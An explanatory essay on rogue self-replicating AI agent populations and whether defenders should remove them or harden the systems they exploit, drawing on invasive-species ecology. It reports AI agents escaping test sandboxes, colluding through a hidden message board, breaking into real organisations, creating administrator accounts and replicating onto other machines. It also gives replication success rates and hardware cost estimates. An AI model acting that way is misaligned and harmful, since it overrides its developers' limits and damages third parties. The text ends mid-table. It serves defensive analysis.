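# Removing rogue AI agents versus repairing the weaknesses they exploit

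## Rogue AI populations and what they need to survive

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by running commands, calling other software and reacting to the results. A rogue AI population is a set of such agents that runs without anyone's authorisation and can add further agents to itself. As of late October 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed one outside a laboratory, though researchers had shown many of the separate steps in experiments. A defender facing such a population could, broadly, either remove the agents or repair the weaknesses they exploit.

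Suppose a company discovers unknown agents on servers it had left open to the internet. The agents use the company's processors to run their model, scan for other open servers and leaked passwords, and start new agents wherever they get in. The security team can remove the agents by finding and stopping their processes, deleting their files and closing the accounts they use, or it can secure the servers by setting passwords, replacing stolen keys and patching the software. A small team with one weekend will probably do only one of these well. If it removes the agents but leaves the servers open, a copy on another network can find the same servers later. If it only secures the servers, the agents already inside may keep running and spreading to other people's machines.

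Removal is any action aimed at the agents themselves, such as finding them, shutting them down, deleting them or cutting off their accounts. Their habitat is everything they need or exploit, including computing hardware, credentials (passwords, keys and other proofs of identity), money, insecure software, dependent infrastructure and slow institutions. Habitat restoration is any action that repairs weaknesses in that habitat, regardless of which agent or person might exploit them. It consists of hardening, which makes computers, accounts and software harder to take over, and resilience, which lets services and institutions keep working or recover during an attack or an emergency shutdown.

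The vocabulary comes from ecology, where people who manage land or water overrun by a foreign species face a similar decision. Ecologists distinguish between invaders that cause the decline around them ("drivers") and those that thrive on damage done by something else ("passengers"). It is an open question how well that distinction fits software agents.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models the growth of a rogue AI population using three quantities. κ is the number of chances an agent gets to add another agent in a given interval, and p is the probability that a chance succeeds. The loss rate, μ, is the share of the population that defenders shut down, or that fails for other reasons, in the same interval. Each agent adds κp agents on average, so the population grows when κp exceeds μ, or equivalently when p exceeds μ/κ. With four chances a week and a weekly loss rate of 20%, a success rate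 above 5% is enough. If κ is no larger than μ, the population cannot grow even when every attempt succeeds. Removing agents raises μ, while hardening systems lowers p and may also lower κ by leaving fewer machines worth trying.

### Break-ins, break-outs and self-sustaining agents

News reports use "rogue AI" for agents that break into someone else's system, agents that escape their developer's test environment, and agents that sustain themselves on hardware, accounts and money that their developer does not control. Only the last kind can form a rogue AI population.

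An AI agent does not need to replicate to break into a network. CX Today's *First Fully Autonomous AI Ransomware Campaign Raises the Stakes for Enterprise Cybersecurity* describes an attack that the security firm Sysdig investigated and attributed to an actor it named JADEPUFFER. A language model explored the victim's network, stole credentials and deployed ransomware. Sysdig saw no evidence that a person intervened directly during the attack.

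Break-outs drew wide attention in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described Claude models reaching the internet during security tests and entering the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had found these incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. It later disclosed that the scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Even with records of its own agents, Anthropic took until August at the earliest to notice the January break-in, and defenders without such records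 may take even longer.

Some researchers object to calling these agents rogue. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News (2026) that the agents had done what their training rewarded, inside very poorly secured test environments. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne attributed the Hugging Face attack to negligence. Both objections concern the cause of the agents' behavior, but who can still stop an agent matters more to a defender. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, distinguished agents by where they run. A developer can switch off a model running on its own machines, but nobody can switch off an agent once it has obtained outside hardware, by paying for it or by hiding from whoever pays.

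People may also release such agents on purpose. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, treat deliberate release by criminals or states and replication on an agent's own initiative as separate threat models. They see more obstacles to the second, because the most capable rogue systems would first have to copy out or recreate their own weights, the large files of numbers that make up a trained model. A network of hijacked machines that its owner still controls is not strictly a rogue population, but it could become one if the owner lost control, and it exploits the same weaknesses.

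### METR's threat model of 2024, and what has changed since

METR, a research group that measures how well AI models work on their own, introduced the rogue replication threat model in November 2024. In this scenario, an AI model spreads beyond its developer's control, copies of it acquire computing power, the population grows, the agents evade attempts to shut them down, and the population becomes able to do serious harm. According to Air and colleagues, METR defined agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The scenario was a forecast in 2024, and two years of experiments have since produced better evidence for some steps than for others.

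A model can now spread without being stolen, because developers publish the weights of fairly capable models. Anyone can download these models and remove their safety training by fine-tuning them. The strongest models remain closed, but Air and colleagues found that the weaker open models were capable enough to replicate against easy targets.

Computing power is a harder constraint. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News in September 2026 that fears of self-replicating agents were unrealistic because the smart models need massive data centres and few places in the world could host them. That is true of the largest systems, but two of the models that replicated in the experiment by Air and colleagues fit on a single A100, a data-centre processor that rents for one to two dollars an hour. An agent that earned or stole about fifty dollars a day could cover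 that rent. Hacking into such hardware would be harder because few internet-facing servers have suitable processors, and Air and colleagues think that finding exploitable ones is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

A third possibility is to use a model that someone else is already running. According to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026), the security firms SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting AI models. About half could carry out automated actions as well as generate text. Ollama requires no password by default, and an intruder who reaches such a server does not have to install anything large because the model is already there.

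Cheap household devices are a much poorer habitat, but a very large one. Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined it for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They used Kimwolf as their yardstick, a network of more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026) reports their estimate that a fleet of similar size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, with the combined power of at most about 40 H100s, a faster data-centre processor. The largest model that replicated in the experiment by Air and colleagues needs two H100s, so the whole fleet would have the raw power to run about twenty copies of it.

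Growth speed varies widely with the hardware. On well-equipped servers, Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per replication, which they compared with the median of ten days a business takes to detect an intruder. On cheap devices, Zhou and Freeman expect a population to take days to double. Setting up a small model alone took 28 to 51 hours in their tests, according to Centrum.cz. Slower growth gives defenders more time for each round of removal, but a slow population's copies are in homes all over the world, with no central point to shut off.

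Air and colleagues describe how the leading developers gave these abilities less weight in their safety policies even as the abilities grew. Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a threshold for stricter safeguards. It reduced this to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved autonomous replication from a tracked category to a research category, where it no longer holds up a model's release.

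### How far replication experiments have got

Most early evaluations tested the parts of replication one at a time. RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025, covers obtaining resources, copying weights out, deploying a copy on new hardware and keeping it running there. On RepliBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families of tasks. This measure is generous because it requires only one success in ten attempts, and Black and colleagues didn't test the tasks as one sequence. If four independent steps each succeed half the time, all four succeed together in about 6% of tries.

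The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that measured self-replication capability had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but it saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether models are inclined to replicate. They gave 21 models control of a computing cluster and realistic maintenance work, such as keeping an online service fast under heavy load, without telling them to replicate. More than half showed a tendency to start more copies of themselves than the work needed. In the load task, Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct did so in all ten trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in none, although both were equally able to replicate. This is weaker evidence about rogue agents than it sounds, because the models had permission to use the cluster and adding copies of a service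 is an ordinary way to handle load. The experiment mostly detected waste and poor judgement.

Air and colleagues, who work at Palisade Research, were by their own account the first to join hacking and replication in a single test. They told each model to break into a second machine and install a complete working copy of a model there, together with the software that lets it act as an agent. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Several models often refused the task, and the success rates look quite different once refusals count as failures:

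| Model | Successes in runs without refusal | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
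| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

For the open-weight models, the higher rate is the one to plan around, because whoever releases such a model can train away its refusals. The pace of change may matter more than any single figure. Claude Opus 4.6 was released nine months after Opus 4.

A population also needs its copies to make copies. Air and colleagues started new runs from machines that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had already taken over, and the success rate fell from 19% on the first machine to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, excluding refusals. At these rates, a chain with one try at each machine would succeed on all three about once in a thousand attempts, though agents outside a laboratory could try again. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain from a machine in Canada through others in the United States, Finland and India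 in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction.

The targets were easy because each had one simple, deliberate weakness, had none of the layers of defence that businesses normally install, and stored login details where a successful intruder would find them. The researchers also supplied the target's address and made sure it had enough processing power. The experiment therefore provides a good deal of evidence about what follows a successful break-in, but little about how often an agent would break into a defended machine.

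The Anthropic study has a similar gap in a different place. Zhou and Freeman found that a model with nine billion parameters, small by current standards, could set itself up on eight of nine types of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives the fullest account of the other results. Fifteen linked television boxes, costing about $55 each, ran a larger model at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, or about 34,000 a day. In a test of spreading, GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had left the devices' entry port unprotected. GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, was far too big to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each one. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence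 without GLM-5.2's help.

None of the models that fit on the cheap devices could replicate reliably. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the level of GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. That is an extrapolation, and it concerns a simplified test in which the models did not have to break in.

### The search for a population in the wild

The nearest known case became public on 21 October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Symantec set up a decoy imitating an unprotected AI server and, during the summer, captured the full instructions of an agent that tried to use it. Its makers designed it to find AI models that other people had left exposed, run on them at the owners' expense, steal credentials, install cryptocurrency miners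 and reinfect machines it had already compromised. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quotes Symantec's judgment that the design was "meant to sustain itself", because each compromise could pay for the next.

There is no good evidence that the agent has sustained itself. The decoy did not execute the agent's tools, so Symantec learned what the agent was supposed to do but not what it had done elsewhere. TechRadar calls the campaign rather widespread but adds that Symantec gives no number of victims, and iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека* reports that the researchers have no evidence of large real attacks. The decoy recorded more than 127,000 outside requests, but Infobae notes that most came from parties looking for open AI servers.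 The figure therefore shows how much interest such servers attract and can't be used to estimate the number of rogue agents. The agent also had human operators, who had built it and chosen its aims.

Zhou and Freeman wrote in October, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). No public report up to late October 2026 contradicts them. This is only moderately reassuring, since agents on television boxes that nobody inspects could go unreported for a long time. Cybernews quotes the Anthropic researchers' closing advice, which is to harden systems so that replicators cannot spread easily and to prepare for "a world where they are here to stay". They evidently do not expect removal to eliminate replicators completely.

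## What happened when ecologists removed invasive species

Invasive species often dominate places where native species are in decline, but they may not have caused the decline. A foreign grass that covers a meadow may have crowded out the native flowers, or it may have spread over ground the flowers had already lost to farming, grazing or the end of regular fires. Ecologists can test these explanations by removing the grass from some plots, leaving it in others, and recording whether the native plants come back.

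### Drivers, passengers and back-seat drivers

MacDougall and Turkington (2005), in *Are invasive species the drivers or passengers of change in degraded ecosystems?*, tested whether dominant invaders drive the decline of native plants or are passengers that benefit from other damage, such as habitat loss or a change in how often the land burns. Removing a driver should let native plants recover, for example because they regain the light and space it took. If the invader is a passenger, removing it should change little, because the other damage also keeps the native species rare.

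Bauer (2012), in *Invasive species*, argued that some invaders fit neither description and called them back-seat drivers. They rely on earlier damage to establish themselves and then add damage of their own. Didham and colleagues (2005), in *Are invasive species the drivers of ecological change?*, had already described a case from Hawaii that fits this definition. An invasive gecko competed with a native gecko for insects and reduced the native's numbers, but only where people had altered the habitat so that the insects gathered in clumps.

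Bauer's definition implies that managers should act on both the invader and the habitat, because removing the invader leaves the damage that let it in, and an established invader may continue to suppress the native species even after the habitat is repaired. The table gives the expected result of each action. The predictions for habitat repair follow from the definitions, and a removal experiment cannot test them.

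| Type of invader | Role of earlier damage | Result of removing only the invader | Result of repairing only the habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Not needed | Native species recover | Native species remain suppressed |
| Passenger | Causes the decline | Little changes | Native species recover, and the invader may lose its advantage |
| Back-seat driver | Lets the invader establish itself | Partial recovery, with a high risk of reinvasion | Partial recovery, because the invader continues to do harm |

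Reinvasion here means the return of the same invader, or the arrival of another, after a removal.

### The oak savanna experiment

MacDougall and Turkington ran their experiment in a Garry oak savanna in British Columbia, a grassland with scattered oaks. Only 1 to 5% of the original habitat remains in the region, according to Didham and colleagues, and people have long prevented the fires that used to burn through it. Introduced plants make up 80 to 90% of the plant mass. Two of them, Kentucky bluegrass and orchard grass, covered roughly 50 to 80% of the ground at the study site and seemed very likely to have caused the native plants' decline.

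The researchers mowed the two grasses in some plots, pulled them out by the roots in others and left the rest alone. They repeated this in different seasons and on deep and shallow soil, and followed the plots for three years. In a separate test, they sowed seeds to find out whether some species were rare only because their seeds never arrived.

Mowing and weeding both let in more light and exposed bare soil, without changing soil moisture or nitrogen. Total plant growth fell, and forbs (flowering plants that are neither grasses nor woody) gradually replaced the grasses as the dominant plants. Of 79 species, 36 declined or did not respond once the grass had gone, which implies that the other 43 benefited. Most of the gain went to native forbs already growing in the plots. Very few new perennials, native or foreign, established themselves within the three years.

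Some native seedlings from the sown seeds survived even under the untouched grass, though more survived where the researchers had removed it. Some species were therefore rare partly because they lacked seed, not only because the grasses competed with them. The grasses made the shortage worse, because native plants growing among them produced fewer seeds.

MacDougall and Turkington also looked at which kinds of plant gained most. If the grasses dominated because they were better at capturing resources, removing them should have helped similar plants most, since those need the same resources. Instead, forbs and woody plants, which are the least similar to grasses, responded most strongly. The researchers concluded that environmental conditions, especially the long absence of fire, mattered more than competition, and that the grasses were mainly passengers. They also found that the grasses helped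 by keeping woody plants from taking over the savanna and by sheltering native seedlings when the researchers mowed in autumn.

More than half of the species benefited from removal, so the results support the passenger model less strongly than the conclusion suggests. Camas, a native forb, produced more flowers after weeding on shallow soil. *Invasive perennial grasses in Quercus garryana meadows of southwestern British Columbia* (MacDougall, 2002) reports an earlier trial near Duncan, British Columbia, in which burning, mowing and selective removal all increased native cover and the total number of species. MacDougall's 2004 doctoral thesis, *Joint effects of competition, recruitment limitation, and fire suppression in an invaded oak savanna ecosystem*, concluded that competition and a lack of seed acted together. Didham and colleagues suggest treating driver and passenger as extremes of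 a more general model, in which habitat damage and the invader both contribute. On this evidence, the two grasses seem much like back-seat drivers, contributing to native decline alongside habitat damage.

The thesis also suggests why removing the grasses once might not be enough. Burning changed the savanna from grass-dominated to forb-dominated. However, forbs grow less and leave less dead material to burn, so fires could not continue year after year, and the grasses could return. MacDougall inferred that the savanna used to alternate between grasses and forbs, until people stopped the fires and left many areas dominated by grasses.

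Managers may be able to restore this disturbance without lighting fires, which are impractical near houses. MacDougall and Turkington, in *Does the type of disturbance matter for the restoration of fire-suppressed Garry Oak savanna?*, compared burning with mowing and raking over four years. Both worked equally well at suppressing the grasses and helping the native plants. The time of year mattered more, because damaged grasses were more likely to die in the summer sun than in autumn.

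### Cases in which native species recovered

Predators are probably the clearest examples of drivers. The New York Times (2008) reported that Sax and Gaines had analyzed all documented vertebrate extinctions linked to invasive species and found that introduced predators such as foxes, cats and rats had caused four-fifths of them. Competition from introduced species showed little sign of causing extinctions. Sax explained that a predator can eat its prey wherever the prey lives, while a competitor is more likely to leave its rivals some places to survive. Eradicating introduced mammals from islands has accordingly brought substantial gains for native wildlife.

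Some invasive plants also behave like drivers. *Pittosporum undulatum* is a tree native to south-eastern Australia that has become invasive both inside and outside that range. *Integrating the Passenger-Driver hypothesis and plant community functional traits* (O'Leary, Burd and colleagues, 2018) studied ten plant communities across Victoria, comparing places where managers had removed the tree 1 to 14 years earlier with nearby places it still dominated and with remnants of eucalyptus bushland.

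Few plant species grew under dense *Pittosporum*. After removal, the number of species rose, particularly among native plants, and the cleared areas became more similar to the bushland remnants over time. *Pittosporum* itself remained very scarce there. These results are what one would expect if it were a driver. However, the sites may have differed in other ways before clearing, so the comparison is less conclusive than a randomized experiment. The nearby bushland may also have supplied seeds that a more isolated site would lack.

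Li and Lv's *How does plant diversity recover after invasive species removal?* describes a three-year experiment in an abandoned field in China overrun by Canadian goldenrod and other invaders. The researchers removed the dominant invader from some plots, only the other invaders from a second group, all invaders from a third, and none from the rest. Diversity recovered after removal. New species arrived and fewer existing ones disappeared, but the largest change was in how evenly the remaining species shared the ground. Distantly related plants that grew in different ways became more prominent. The full paper, *Multidimensional diversity recovery following invasive species removal* (2025), concludes that such shifts in abundance are a critical and often overlooked part of recovery. A manager who only counted species could miss much of this improvement.

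Diversity can recover well before the original mixture of species does. *Decoupling of plant and microbial communities following long-term removal of an invasive grass* (2025) reports a nine-year experiment in central Texas that compared plots cleared of yellow bluestem with invaded and native grassland. The number of plant species and the cover of native grasses and forbs rebounded within one to three years, but after eight years the cleared plots still had a different mix of species from the native grassland. Whether the removal succeeded depends on whether the aim was to have plenty of native plants or to restore a particular community.

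### Removing trees and their litter in a Florida mangrove

In *Community-ecosystem interactions control plant biodiversity change before and after mangrove restoration*, Oberle, Bustetter and colleagues tested whether killing invasive trees is enough or whether managers also have to clear up what the trees leave behind. They ran the experiment in Florida, on a mound of sand that dredging had left in a mangrove. Introduced Brazilian peppertree, Australian pine and carrotwood had colonised the mound, and a thick litter of dead leaves, twigs and other plant material covered the soil.

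The researchers left the vegetation intact in six plots. In another six, contractors felled the invasive trees, poisoned the stumps and left the wood on the ground. In twelve more, they shredded most of the trees with a forestry mulcher but killed the largest Australian pines where they stood. The researchers then cleared the dead wood, loose litter and mulch from six of these plots and added more litter to the other six.

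About eight months later they counted the seedlings in small survey squares, each a quarter of a square metre. The total number of plant species had risen from 3 to 19, and 11 of the 16 new species were native. The treatments produced different results:

| Treatment | Change in number of species per survey square | Change in seedling cover |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | Not significant | Not significant |
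| Trees killed and left in place | Not significant | Not significant |
| Trees mulched, litter added | Up by 1.01 | Not significant |
| Trees mulched, litter removed | Up by 1.58 | Up by 20.4% |

Oberle and colleagues' main conclusion is that native seedlings recovered only after both trees and litter were removed. This holds for seedling cover, but the number of species also rose where the litter remained. The mulcher may have helped in both cases by letting in more light than the felled trees did.

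A bigger difficulty is that the untreated plots also changed, and the gains in treated plots did not differ significantly from those changes (p = 0.09 for the number of species and p = 0.10 for cover). The researchers suggest that removing the surrounding trees may have let more wind-borne seeds reach the untreated plots, which would have made the treatments look less effective than they were. They also surveyed fewer untreated plots than treated ones. The experiment is therefore suggestive evidence for clearing the litter, and it covers only the first few months. The researchers also left the mound of dredged sand in place, so even a complete recovery of native plants would not have restored the mangrove that existed before the dredging.

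### Four reasons why removal may not restore an ecosystem

Removing an invasive species may not help native species if the invader did not cause their decline. Concilio (2017) removed cheatgrass, an invasive annual grass, and found little effect on the abundance or composition of native plants. Cheatgrass was most dominant where the soil had more nitrogen and the winter was wet. Pollution and climate change have made these conditions more common, and removing the grass addresses neither cause.

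Animals can also cause damage that people blame on an invasive plant. Gonzales and Arcese (2008), in *Herbivory More Limiting than Competition on Early and Established Native Plants in an Invaded Meadow*, returned to the Garry oak meadows and found that grazing and browsing held the native plants back more than competition did. Removing the foreign grasses there without addressing the grazing would have left the larger problem in place. Several pressures can also act at once. *Multiple stressors prevent gains in native plant diversity following invasive species removal* (Collings, Endriss and Dávalos, 2023) attributes the lack of gains to such a combination.

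Even when the invader did cause the decline, its effects can outlast it. In a laboratory-dish experiment on the Florida trees, Oberle and colleagues estimated that 39% of carrotwood seeds would survive as seedlings for a year on bare sand, compared with 65% with Australian pine litter. The estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that one invader's litter could help the next. Around the North American Great Lakes, litter from invasive cattails shades out native seedlings, and removing the litter alone has increased the number of plant species there. Other lasting effects, such as changes in soil nutrients or chemicals that suppress plant growth, are much harder to remove. Not every invader leaves lasting effects in the soil, however. In the Texas experiment, the soil microbes in invaded, cleared and native plots were equally diverse and similar in composition.

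A native species can also return only if it has surviving plants, seeds in the soil or nearby populations to regrow from, and a small, isolated remnant may have none of these. This was a large part of the problem in the oak savanna, where MacDougall's 2002 trial had already found that native plants depended mainly on seed reaching the site. Sowing can supply that seed, and a five-year experiment at ten sites between British Columbia and Oregon's Willamette Valley combined it with mowing, burning and herbicides. According to *Restoring Invaded Pacific Northwest Prairies*, some combinations brought large improvements, but the best combination varied from site to site. If a species has died out completely, its source cannot be replaced.

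Finally, another invader may take the space. When MacDougall and Turkington burned or mowed areas of shallow soil, foreign plants that had been rare there multiplied. In *Invader removal restructures multitrophic communities and triggers secondary invasion*, Jacobs, Goodrich and Warren report a similar problem after managers removed European buckthorn. Clearing an invader frees light and nutrients for whichever plants reach them first, which may well be other invaders. The original invader can also grow back from seed. Managers who want native plants to benefit therefore have to plan for what will grow on the cleared ground.

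Removing more of the invaders will not necessarily solve these problems. *When does invasive species removal lead to ecological recovery?* (Prior, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 151 studies, according to a count by the conservation group Island Conservation (2018). The review found that recovery was no more likely after complete eradication than after the removal of at least 90% of the invaders. This suggests that native species' recovery depends largely on something other than the last few invaders. Those survivors can still breed, however, and managers may have to keep suppressing them indefinitely.

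### What a removal experiment can establish

Removing an invader also disturbs the land, which can hide the invader's effect. McDougall, Miles and Wright (2025), in *Ox-eye daisy (Leucanthemum vulgare Lam.) invasion has only a small effect*, addressed this by running two experiments side by side on high grassland in Kosciuszko National Park, Australia. Starting in 2013, they sprayed herbicide on 20 plots with the daisy and sowed about 20,000 daisy seeds in each of 20 plots without it. They compared each group with 20 untreated plots and followed them all for 11 years. In 2015 they cut about half of the plots almost to the ground to imitate a fire.

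The daisy reduced the number of other species only in the plots that the researchers had both sown and cut. Undisturbed grassland appeared to resist it. This is good evidence that the daisy acts as a back-seat driver there, although McDougall and colleagues do not use the term. In the other experiment, the herbicide itself reduced diversity. Most measures returned to their earlier levels within 11 years, but one native forb did not fully recover. Preventing reinvasion would require repeated spraying, even though the invader's overall effect on diversity was small.

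Few studies of invasive plants are as careful as this one. McDougall and colleagues cite a review in which more than half of the findings about the effects of invasive plants were based only on observation, and most of the studies lasted less than a year. A study that short would have missed both the slow recovery from the herbicide in Australia and the persistent differences in species composition in Texas.

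Removing an invasive species can help show whether it caused native species to decline, and sometimes reverses the decline. Recovery is easier to interpret than a lack of recovery. If native species recover in cleared plots but not in comparable untouched ones, the invader was probably holding them back. If they do not recover, the invader may be a passenger that did not cause the decline. Didham and colleagues point out that it may also be a driver that has changed the ecosystem too much for removal alone to reverse. Researchers can narrow down why native species have not recovered by adding seed to some cleared plots, clearing litter from others and fencing grazing animals out of a third group. The claim that removal rarely restores an ecosystem is therefore a reasonable prediction only for passengers. Removing a driver can be enough if its effects do not outlast it, native species can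 still reach the site and no other invader gets there first.

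## Diagnosing whether the agents or the weaknesses cause the harm

A removal experiment can take ecologists several years. A defender who finds unknown agents on a network has to decide within hours, usually from incomplete logs and with no untouched network for comparison. The distinction between drivers and passengers can still help if the defender asks in advance what each action would achieve, although nobody appears to have tested the distinction on software agents.

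### Four questions for a defender

The diagnosis depends on whether criminals or other agents would use the same opening if the rogue agents were gone. If the opening is a password that anyone can find online, they probably would, and removing the agents would only change who does the damage. Old logs can provide evidence, because they may show intruders using the opening before the agents arrived. If only an unusually capable agent could have found the opening, removing the agents achieves more.

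The diagnosis also depends on whether the agents, if left running after the defender closed the opening, could find another with similar time, computing power and risk of detection. Agents that depend on unprotected AI servers will struggle once the owners set passwords, but agents that can discover new flaws in well-maintained software may lose only a day or two.

A defender also needs to know whether the agents create new weaknesses as they spread. They may add administrator accounts, publish stolen keys or alter software that other people rely on. Repairing the original weakness doesn't fix the new ones, and the agents can create more each day until they are removed.

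The final question is whether the damage would repair itself once the agents were gone. An overloaded service usually recovers when the traffic stops, but a leaked key remains usable until somebody replaces it, and stolen data cannot be taken back. As with the Florida trees and their litter, a lack of recovery after removal does not prove that the agents were harmless.

| Would others use the same opening? | Would the agents find another? | Do they create new weaknesses? | Would the damage repair itself? | Diagnosis | Strategy favoured |
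|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Not necessarily | Mostly | Driver | Removal |
| Yes | No | No | No, because others would continue it | Passenger | Habitat restoration |
| Yes | Not at first, but increasingly | Yes | Only partly | Back-seat driver | Both |

Many real cases will not match a row exactly. If others would exploit the same weakness and the agents could also easily find another, neither strategy is enough alone, even if the agents create no new weaknesses. If neither is true, either strategy should work, and the defender can choose whichever takes fewer resources. If a driver leaves lasting damage, the defender needs to remove it and then clean up the damage.

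The answers can also change during an incident. Agents that depend on one leaked password on Monday may have created their own accounts by Wednesday, so replacing the password will no longer keep them out.

### The OpenAI agents at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case for testing the questions. The two main accounts are OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR staff carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

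OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal store of software packages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

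OpenAI could still switch these agents off, so they were not a rogue AI population. But the incident included something close to an experiment in repairing weaknesses and something close to an experiment in removing agents.

OpenAI repaired the package store first. The agents' heavy use of the store had made it unavailable late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day and brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July. Engineers withdrew a login many agents shared, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, and restricted the requests agents could make. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed. But on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt store went online, agents reached the public internet again, then exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw. By that afternoon they also had a new message board.

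The agents had therefore found another opening with what looks like modest effort. But the repair was narrow, because the agents could still reach the store and the store could still reach the internet. After 20 July OpenAI removed the store from that research environment and initially blocked all outgoing connections. It shut down the agents at about the same time, so we can't tell from the incident whether the broader repair would have been enough on its own.

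The accidental removal happened at around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at once. They included all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why they stopped, but suspects that some outside process killed them. The attack had already slowed considerably by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. One would expect this slowdown if the agents that stopped had been driving the attack, although METR also attributes it to the agents' failure to find what they were looking for.

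The removal was incomplete, and its effect did not last. On 13 July some of the remaining agents modified a private Hugging Face code repository, and others stole a key that could create administrator logins for OpenAI's package store. On 19 July there was, in ecological terms, a reinvasion made easier by the previous invader. Agents running on a different internal model found key material that the earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access.

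The cause differs from one harm to another. For the exposed credentials, the cause seems to be the weakness itself. The agents found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, and login details for another service in a public archive of pasted text. Anyone else could have used these, and only replacing them would have solved the problem. The agents did cause the outage on 4 July, through their own traffic. They also created many new weaknesses. On 20 July OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made, disabled 311 areas of the store that the agents had used for messages, and began rebuilding a cluster, a database and storage systems.

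Taken as a whole, the agents behaved most like a back-seat driver, which favours combining removal with restoration.

Slow institutional responses were also among the conditions that let the agents operate. One of OpenAI's internal teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI now believes that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate benefits from hindsight, but it suggests that repairing an institution can speed up the removal of agents, so the two strategies do not always compete for the same effort.

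The test also contributed. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI, and some of these were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks might have prevented much of the trouble with little downside, but agents will sometimes face impossible tasks in real work too.

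### The break-ins by Anthropic's models

The Claude models that entered three organisations' systems did so during security tests that were misconfigured to allow internet access. Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini also hacked three companies in cybersecurity experiments. If models from several developers do similar things in similar conditions, replacing one model with another is unlikely to solve the problem. This suggests that weaknesses in the test environments cause the harm, which is the passenger diagnosis.

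A list of break-ins is weak evidence, however, because it leaves out the tests in which a model had the same unintended access and did nothing wrong. If most models ignored that access and a few used it, the choice of agent would matter more than the list suggests. Checking this requires the total number of misconfigured tests for each model, including those in which it did nothing wrong.

### AISI's 122 runs on the live internet

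The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published figures of this kind. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The figures by model follow from AISI's totals:

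| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
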